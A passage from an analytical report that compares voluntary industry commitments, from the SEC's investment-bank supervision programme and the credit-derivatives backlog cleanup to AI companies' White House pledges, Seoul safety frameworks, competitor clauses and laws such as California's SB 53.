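### How far the programme caused the failures

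Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, ended the programme on 26 September 2008. By then, Lehman had filed for bankruptcy, Merrill Lynch had agreed to a sale, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were moving under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Cox said the crisis had made it clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". He argued that banks' freedom to leave whenever they liked had weakened the programme's mandate.

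Three days earlier Cox had given the Senate a different explanation. According to his testimony on the SEC website, the programme had borrowed its methods of measuring capital and liquidity from commercial banking, where they had produced similarly bad results. This weakens the case against voluntary membership, because many commercial banks got into trouble even though their supervision was compulsory. The investment banks also had good reasons to stay, since by leaving they would have lost their favourable capital treatment and put their European business at risk.

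Cox's argument about the mandate has some support. The inspector general concluded that SEC staff acted as though they could not demand more capital from Bear Stearns while its capital ratio stayed above 10 per cent. The staff may have held back because the bank could leave the voluntary programme, or they may have trusted the ratio.

Another dispute concerns debt. Cox described Bear Stearns as a well-capitalised bank that suffered a "run on the bank". Lee Pickard, a former head of the SEC division that later ran the programme, blamed inadequate capital and the lack of limits on borrowing. Bond investors had shown doubts about the bank before the run. Bear Stearns had recently issued ten-year bonds at 3.62 percentage points above the government's borrowing rate, and by March 2008 they were trading at 4.60 points above it. The SEC Office of Inspector General thought it "entirely possible"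 that thin capital had made lenders unwilling to help, but did not claim to show that poor supervision caused the collapse.

Bear Stearns's ratio of 33 to 1 does not show that the SEC allowed borrowing to double from the debt limit of 15 times capital in its rules before the programme. That limit applied to the banks' brokerage subsidiaries, not their parent companies, and a subsidiary could choose a different test instead. The 33 to 1 ratio covers the whole of Bear Stearns and measures assets, not debt. The SEC can more fairly be criticised for setting no limit on the parent company's borrowing after gaining oversight of it. All five of these banks were in the programme, so it is hard to say how they would have fared without it. The programme failed to restrain Bear Stearns, but the evidence does not establish that it made the bank more reckless.

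### The backlog of unconfirmed trades

While the programme was running, the same five banks joined a voluntary effort that worked. It concerned credit derivatives, which resemble insurance on a loan or bond. The buyer pays a regular premium, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. GAO's *Credit Derivatives* (2007) reports that the notional amount of these contracts, the sum used to calculate payments, grew from nearly $1 trillion in 2001 to more than $34 trillion in 2006. The notional amount could far exceed the underlying debt. When the car-parts maker Delphi filed for bankruptcy in 2005, about $28 billion of contracts referred to only $5.2 billion of its bonds and loans.

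After each trade, the two sides were supposed to confirm the terms in writing, often by fax, but their staff could not keep up. Hedge funds added to the problem by transferring their side of a contract to another dealer without telling the original one. The original dealer might learn of the change only when a premium arrived from a different firm, sometimes 90 days or more later. If a trade was unconfirmed, a mistake about the price, or even about who owed the money, could go unnoticed until a borrower defaulted.

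The standard contract already required a hedge fund to get consent before a transfer. But a dealer that insisted on this could lose the fund's business to a dealer that did not, so no dealer could end transfers without consent on its own. The British regulator wrote to dealers about the backlog in February 2005. In July Corrigan, who had chaired the Derivatives Policy Group, recommended that some banks consider trading less until they had reduced the backlog, according to American Banker's *Credit Derivative Market's Growth Slowed in 2d Half*.

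On 15 September 2005 the New York Fed called 14 major dealers to a meeting, along with supervisors from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. *Major dealers issue joint letter to Fed on credit derivatives*, a trade-press report, said the meeting had apparently succeeded in "coercing" the industry to act together. At the end of that month the dealers had 153,860 unconfirmed trades, 97,650 of them more than 30 days old.

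The dealers answered with a joint letter in October. The New York Fed's *Statement Regarding Developments in the Credit Derivatives Markets* (2005) welcomed their targets and deadlines. The New York Fed reported that every dealer met the first target, a 30 per cent cut by the end of January. According to the New York Fed (2006), all 14 promised in March to make a 70 per cent cut by the end of June. The table gives the group's results, as reported by GAO.

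| Date | Target cut | Trades unconfirmed for more than 30 days | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2005 | Starting point | 97,650 | |
| 31 January 2006 | 30% | 45,288 | 54% |
| 30 April 2006 | 50% | 27,405 | 72% |
| 30 June 2006 | 70% | 15,997 | 84% |
| 31 October 2006 | | 5,558 | 94% |

Staff from pairs of dealers met and compared their records until nearly all their trades matched. The share of trades that the dealers confirmed electronically also rose from 46 to 85 per cent in just over a year. By the end of November 2005, two thousand firms had signed an agreement to seek consent before transferring a contract, and the major dealers had promised to answer each request within two hours.

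Some of this improvement would probably have happened anyway, because the electronic system had been running since late 2003. However, the dealers told GAO that the regulators had sped up automation and helped persuade reluctant customers to sign the agreement on transfers.

### The five tests

| Test | Derivatives Policy Group, 1995 | SEC programme, 2004 to 2008 | Trade backlog, 2005 to 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
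| Coverage | Six securities firms; three insurers' dealers stayed outside | Five large investment banks, plus two banks under the Federal Reserve | 14 major dealers, American and foreign |
| Precision | A clear list of reports, but no limit on risk | Minimum capital and liquidity, with no limit on total borrowing | Percentage cuts by fixed dates |
| Verification | Firms' own models; auditors gave no opinion on them | SEC staff, who saw problems and seldom acted | Monthly counts sent to each dealer's regulator |
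| Penalty | None | Weak, because the SEC lacked clear legal authority | No fixed penalty, but supervisors with power over each dealer |
| Cost of leaving | Some damage to reputation | Less favourable capital rules and restrictions in Europe | Little to gain, since the same supervisors remained |

Bear Stearns met the January 2006 target, as did all the other firms, and collapsed two years later, so the firms' character does not explain the difference between the two later schemes. A regulator can count unconfirmed trades every month, and the counts are largely comparable across dealers. Judging whether a bank's mortgages are safe is far harder, especially when the estimate comes from the bank's own models.

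The dealers also wanted to clear the backlog because it reduced their risk of costly mistakes, whereas cutting mortgage holdings would have meant giving up a profitable business. Their main worry was losing customers to a rival that kept accepting transfers without consent, but the agreement made such a rival easy to catch. Nearly all transfers went to another dealer, so the original dealer would eventually discover any breach and who was responsible.

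The New York Fed did not supervise all 14 dealers, but every dealer's supervisor took part in the meetings. A dealer that abandoned the joint letter would still have been supervised. Bank examiners could inspect the work and had already ordered two banks to plan for higher trading volumes. A data company combined the monthly figures so that each dealer and its regulator could compare the dealer's progress with the average.

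The same method produced weaker results for derivatives based on shares, which dealers still processed largely by hand. In November 2006, 17 dealers promised to cut their old unconfirmed trades in these contracts by a quarter before the end of January, and they did. But staff could not keep up with new trading, and the backlog grew from about 31,000 trades in November to about 43,000 by the end of March. Supervisors could make the dealers act together, but a lasting reduction also required a system that could handle the volume of trades.

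Dealers kept sending the New York Fed joint commitments for about five years. Supervisors then began to review the practice as governments introduced binding rules for derivatives, according to *Future of OTC operational commitments under review*. By then the financial crisis had shown that, even with prompt paperwork, a dealer might know exactly who owed it money and still not be paid.

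## The first joint AI pledges, 2023 and 2024, and how well companies kept them

The derivatives dealers wrote their joint letter to supervisors who could inspect them, but no agency had comparable authority over AI companies when their leaders first warned together about their own technology. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include the chief executives of three rival companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the statement.

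The statement does not commit its signatories to anything or name anyone who should act. The center hoped it would "create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. Such knowledge has some value in an assurance problem, but a chief executive can fear extinction and still believe the world is safer if their own company stays ahead.

### Eight promises to the White House

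In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

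Some of the promises were concrete. The companies agreed to limit access to unreleased model weights "to those whose job function requires it" and to set up a programme to detect insider threats. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. An inspector with access to a company's records could tell whether it had kept either promise. Promises to "work toward information sharing" or to support "empowering trust and safety teams" are much harder to check.

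The July text's promises about particular models also applied only to those more powerful than any already released, so they did not cover a model that merely matched the best existing one. The September version compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one, so it also covered weaker developers' next models.

Some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable, as AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement.

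### A deadline at Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. The companies included most of the leading American developers, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Four more joined later. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

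*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, required companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable". Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise would be costly to keep and went much further than anything in the White House document.

Anyone can check whether a company published a framework on time. The promise to stop is harder to check, because the company sets its own thresholds, takes advice from governments "as appropriate", and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It can change its approach if it publicly explains why, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. A company could keep the promise by choosing a threshold it never expected to reach. Responsible Care gave chemical makers similar freedom when it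 let each firm decide how much waste to cut.

### Did rivals follow Anthropic?

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025, Amodei said that "the other companies all followed suit" within a few months. If so, one company's example could lead to joint restraint without a regulator.

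The claim is roughly right about Anthropic's two closest rivals. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, first compared companies' frameworks in August 2024, when it had Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's to compare. Most other companies took longer. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

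The Seoul deadline explains this later group better than Anthropic's example does. Anthropic still gave the others a model, since its policy already set stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities, as the Seoul text later required. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) traces the concept to METR's own work in 2023, so OpenAI and Google DeepMind may have taken the idea from METR as much as from a competitor.

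### Scoring the White House promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed check on the White House promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements.

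The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table shows the average score for each promise and part of the promise's wording.

| Promise | Some of the wording | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | "robust provenance, watermarking, or both" | 92% |
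| Report publicly on models | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases" | 64% |
| Research risks to society | "empowering trust and safety teams" | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | "work toward information sharing" | 53% |
| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | "internal and external red-teaming" | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | "support research and development" | 35% |
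| Reward outsiders who report flaws | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | 34% |
| Protect model weights | "limiting access to model weights" | 17% or 23% |

The top score overstates how well companies did, because many earned full credit for marking audio and images when they produced none. Among the eight companies whose models produced audio or images, the average was still about 84 per cent, the highest for any promise. The bottom score has two values because the paper gives Palantir, a data-analysis company, zero for protecting model weights in one place and full credit in another, but that promise ranks last with either value.

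The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues also found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry association, averaged 74.4 per cent, compared with 40.7 per cent for the rest. These two gaps are largely the same finding, because the Forum's six members are the first seven signatories without Inflection. Inflection, which signed early but never joined the Forum, scored 37 per cent, much like the later signatories. One company is too few to show that Forum membership mattered more than signing early. The Forum's members are also among the largest developers, with more staff to write public documents and more reason to expect scrutiny.

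Whether a company's leaders had signed the extinction statement was a poor predictor of its score. Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI both signed, and their companies each scored 37 per cent. Meta, whose executives did not sign, scored 67 per cent.

### What public documents leave out

A zero can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work without publishing it. Only the promise of public reports required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The need for secrecy only partly excuses the low scores on model weights, because for each indicator under that promise, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

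The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues used only what companies published about themselves, so a leak or newspaper report that contradicted a company's account could not lower its score. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. They did reject some claims. Salesforce, for example, got no credit for rewarding people who report security flaws, because it did not specify that the rewards covered flaws in its AI systems.

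Every indicator counts equally, so a training programme for students is worth as much as a programme to catch spies. A company could leave its model weights unprotected and still score 90 per cent if it did everything else, because only three of the 30 indicators concern weights. The wording of the promises also made scoring harder, and the two researchers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

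A high score also does not show that the promises changed what a company did. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell the models. AI companies in 2023 and 2024 had nothing like the chemical industry's toxic-release reports. The study also scored only companies that had signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to explain what they did differently because of it.

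A government can sometimes notice a broken promise more easily than the public can. At the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The institute could tell without checking the companies' published documents because it was the one waiting for access.

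### Who published a framework

The Seoul deadline fell on 10 February 2025. Nine days later The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that ten of the original 16 signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. Some of the ten had probably published a framework by the deadline, since a company could publish one and still leave out a required part. The group gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

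By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had published nothing that qualified: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts all eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as failing to honour their commitment.

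The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Mistral and Zhipu still had no published framework as of 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had a panel of experts grade nine companies. Mistral came last, just below DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had never signed. Alibaba had not signed either, but scored higher than two signatories, Mistral and xAI. The four highest-scoring companies had all signed, but they were also among the largest American developers, so the Seoul commitments may have had little to do with their scores.

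The strictest requirement in the Seoul text was that a company not develop or deploy a model if it could not control the risk. METR compared the 12 published frameworks and found that half left out at least part of this requirement. Nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon and xAI, for example, covered deployment but not development, and Cohere covered neither.

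The frameworks also vary widely in detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard was demanding, but a company that adopted the best practice already in its peers' frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

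Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors. If one company weakens its safeguards, a rival with such a policy can weaken its own without breaking its promise. The scores are based on the written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice.

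Anthropic has revised its safety policy eight times, according to METR's *Published company policies*. The Seoul text allows companies to revise their policies if they explain the changes, but several leading companies have since used revisions to weaken their pledges to pause. Meanwhile, California and the European Union have given safety frameworks a legal role.

### What the Frontier Model Forum can and cannot do

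Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The first White House promises, made the same month, included one to create or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024. It still had only these six members when its executive director, Meserole (2026), testified before a congressional subcommittee in June 2026.

The Forum publishes technical reports on how to test models and apply safety frameworks. Its founding mandate also included a secure way for companies and governments to share information about risks. It took 20 months to agree on one, and its members signed the agreement in March 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

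- flaws in a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its safety rules;
- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them;
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone develop a biological weapon.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had "successfully shared" such information, including collections of jailbreaks, and had used it to make their models safer. It also announced plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum. The Future of Life Institute points out that the update did not specify which companies shared information or what kinds of incident they covered.

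Members have a good reason to exchange jailbreaks. A technique that defeats one company's safeguards may work against another's, so a warning helps the recipient and does the sender little harm. A member that never shares may also find that others stop sharing with it. Companies have less reason to disclose a newly discovered capability, because competitors may learn how far ahead the company is and perhaps what to work on next. The other members also cannot easily tell when a company is withholding such a discovery. The agreement is therefore likely to work worst when a company has just made a dangerous advance, which is when rivals and governments most need to know.

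The Forum can do little about this because the agreement is voluntary. The Forum has no inspection teams or grades like INPO's, and it has announced no penalty for a member that stays silent. Companies may also brief governments, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary too, and sometimes informal. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since planned a separate body to set safety standards, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

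### The five tests

| Test | White House promises, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 16 companies by 2024, without xAI or any Chinese developer | 20 companies, three of them Chinese, without DeepSeek or Alibaba | Six American companies |
| Precision | A few concrete duties among many vague ones | A clear deadline for a framework, but each company sets its own thresholds | Three kinds of information, but no duty to share a particular item |
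| Verification | None built in; outsiders rely on company documents | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but few can see whether a company follows it | Members see only what others choose to send |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | None announced |
| Cost of leaving | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Loss of other members' warnings |

The White House promises had weaker checks than even the first version of Responsible Care, which required yearly self-assessments. Their most precise clauses, on model weights, were also among the hardest for outsiders to check, which limited their usefulness.

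The Seoul deadline was as easy to check as the derivatives dealers' targets for clearing unconfirmed trades. All the dealers met their first target, but eight of the 20 AI companies had no qualifying framework ten months after their deadline. Writing a policy document is surely easier than matching tens of thousands of trades, but the dealers answered to their supervisors. The AI companies that missed their deadline faced little consequence beyond a bad grade from a watchdog group.

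## January 2025 to June 2026: companies loosen their promises and governments write some into law

The Seoul commitments left companies free to revise their safety frameworks. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published versions that made some safeguards depend on what other developers did. Meanwhile, California, New York and the European Union adopted rules that require such frameworks. These rules legally oblige the companies to keep certain promises, including some that the companies were loosening at the time.

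### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) recommended security levels to stop outsiders from stealing the weights of dangerous models, but the company considered these levels "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applied them. A thief who wants a model that can help build a biological weapon will steal it from whichever company guards it worst, so one company's strong security may achieve little by itself. Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" when it announced the new version. In the framework, it warned that its own adoption "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

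Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 no longer contained the warning and kept only a milder remark that the measures are "most effective when adopted by industry as a whole". But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) allows the company to count competitors' weak safeguards in favour of a release. If similarly capable models with few protections are already public, then "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The company can also accept less security than it recommends if that matches what others apply to similar models.

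Some of the changes made the framework stricter. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at GovAI, an AI policy institute, welcomed the higher security standard and earlier tracking of risks, but objected that the company had not specified who could block a deployment.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a dangerously capable system without comparable protection. It must also meet three conditions:

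- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the clause as a way to respond to "shifts in the frontier landscape". Fortune (2025) reported that it drew criticism from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

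The third condition prevents two companies with the same clause from taking turns undercutting each other, because each would have to stay above the other. It is much weaker when the rival developer never promised anything. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a careless rival's rate 30. The third condition alone would let OpenAI drop to 31. The first condition might forbid such a large drop, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. Its internal Safety Advisory Group also weighs the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and the framework applies none of the three conditions to that step.

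In the same document, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the higher of its two danger levels. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after determining that a forthcoming system, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

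### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) kept a similar promise. If a model needed stronger security than the company had, Anthropic would not train other models as capable until that security was in place.

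Under an exception in a footnote to that version, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, or was about to. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Smaller changes came first. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a commitment that, before building a model at one safety level, it would define the tests for the next. In May, the month it first activated its third-level safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main threat came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, rather than from the few employees able to steal one.

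On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the promise to pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wants to advance the recommendations but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out the promises that depend on competitors and defines a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

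| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to them, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
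| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The appendix does not promise a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards. In that situation both companies would be racing, and a pause would set Anthropic back most. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it rewrote the rule before the exception in its old footnote applied.

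Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to build the safeguards for more advanced models. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought that would go against the policy's purpose.

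The new policy also gave outsiders more to inspect. Anthropic promised a public report on its models' risks every three to six months, and an outside review whenever a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve any risky decision that the company justifies mainly by pointing to its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust power to request outside reviews, and clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective in July, kept the appendix on competitors.

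### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. But he accepted that many people had understood the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. A commenter on the piece replied that Anthropic employees had never described the policy as conditional on other companies, and called the move to a conditional one "massive".

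The old text gives both sides some support. Anyone could read the footnote, but the document's first sentence described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It was reasonable to read that sentence as the promise and the footnote as a rare exception.

Zvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any AI company's safety promises worthless. He also objected to the new standard of a "strong argument" because Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough. Outside reviewers can now criticise that argument in public, but they cannot stop a release.

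### The least careful rival

An unconditional promise depends only on whether the company that made it is willing to keep it. If the promise applies only when every close competitor is careful, it can lapse because of any one of them, including a developer that has never signed anything. If there are five competitors and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being careful, the chance that all five are careful is only 59 per cent.

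Even so, a conditional promise may be worth more than an unconditional one that nobody expects the company to keep. In an assurance problem, it can help reassure the other firms if they can see each other's safeguards. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell which of its scenarios applies. Its promise also carries no penalty, unlike the conditional pledges that succeeded in the model by Han and colleagues.

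The companies' argument that one firm's restraint achieves little is stronger for some dangers than for others. Suppose each of two companies has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If the danger comes from criminals who choose the less protected model, cutting one company's risk to 1 per cent leaves the total risk at 5 per cent. If it comes from independent accidents inside each company, the same cut lowers the total from 9.75 per cent to 5.95 per cent. A careless competitor is therefore a fair reason to doubt the value of guarding against theft when others do not, but a poor reason to run a model that might cause harm by itself. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It includes other public models' weak protections in the assessment of misuse, but does not list them among the considerations for deploying models that could automate AI research.

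### How California's SB 53 works

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that it covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

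The law makes a company's own policy enforceable in five steps:

1. The company publishes a framework on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures its models and governs itself. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
2. It must then follow the framework and review it at least once a year.
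3. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.
4. It reports serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also sends the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally.
5. If it departs from its framework or fails to publish or report, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

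Large developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their framework, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

These rules add the penalty that the Seoul commitments lacked, but they don't require routine inspections. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The fine is also small. Even a company at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day, and a larger company could lose far more than that by delaying a release.

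The law also lets the company decide most of what goes into its framework. If the published framework allows the company to relax its safeguards when a competitor does, the company can do so and still be following the framework. It can legally weaken a promise as long as it publishes the change and justifies it.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for legal purposes. Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* alongside its voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers legal requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI still describes as the foundation of its approach, can go further and use different definitions. The separation lets a company keep an ambitious voluntary policy without a legal duty to follow all of it. If the law enforced the whole policy, the company's lawyers might cut it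 down. But readers may assume that a promise is enforceable when it appears only in the voluntary document. The ban on misleading statements might still apply to such a promise, though a court would first have to decide whether it was false when the company made it.

### New York and the European Union

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the bill legislators originally passed. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

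CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state, federal and foreign approaches up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Voluntary promises thus gave legislators a workable model, but also made it harder to demand more. The state laws may not last, because the federal government wants a national framework that would override them.

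The European Union's rules leave companies less freedom. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, track and report serious incidents, and secure them against attack. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which requires signatories to adopt a safety and security framework. By August 2025 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed and Meta had refused, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

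Meta must still obey the act, but has to show compliance another way. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $100 billion could be fined up to $3 billion, equal to 3,000 maximum fines under SB 53.

### Consumer deception and negligence

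A voluntary promise can also become legally enforceable without a law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against companies that deceive them. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) cites the FTC's cases against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about what their AI products could do. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertised a safety test it had never run.

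Deception law is harder to apply to most safety frameworks. The FTC would have to show that a statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their decisions, and a customer who wants help with spreadsheets may never have read the company's policy on biological weapons. Phrases such as "may consider" are difficult to prove false. A company that announces a weaker policy before acting on it also has a good defence.

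Negligence law, by contrast, applies after someone has suffered harm. An injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a voluntary practice can become part of what counts as reasonable care once experts approve of it and it becomes common. The Canadian chemical makers' lawyers had a similar fear about Responsible Care.

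Competitor clauses could weaken this effect. If leading companies lower their safeguards together, a defendant can argue that its own weak safeguards were normal. Courts do not have to accept that argument. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for sending them out without working radios that could have received storm warnings, even though most of the trade did without such radios. But an injured person may struggle to prove which model contributed to a harm, and a catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Wildeford adds that industries usually learn from their failures, and that this may be impossible if the first failure is severe enough.

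### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no authority or court appears to have penalised a frontier AI company for breaking its safety framework. The existing cases concern other conduct. The FTC's actions were about exaggerated product claims, and the $6 million fine that Wildeford describes was imposed on a political consultant who used a cloned voice of President Biden in robocalls.

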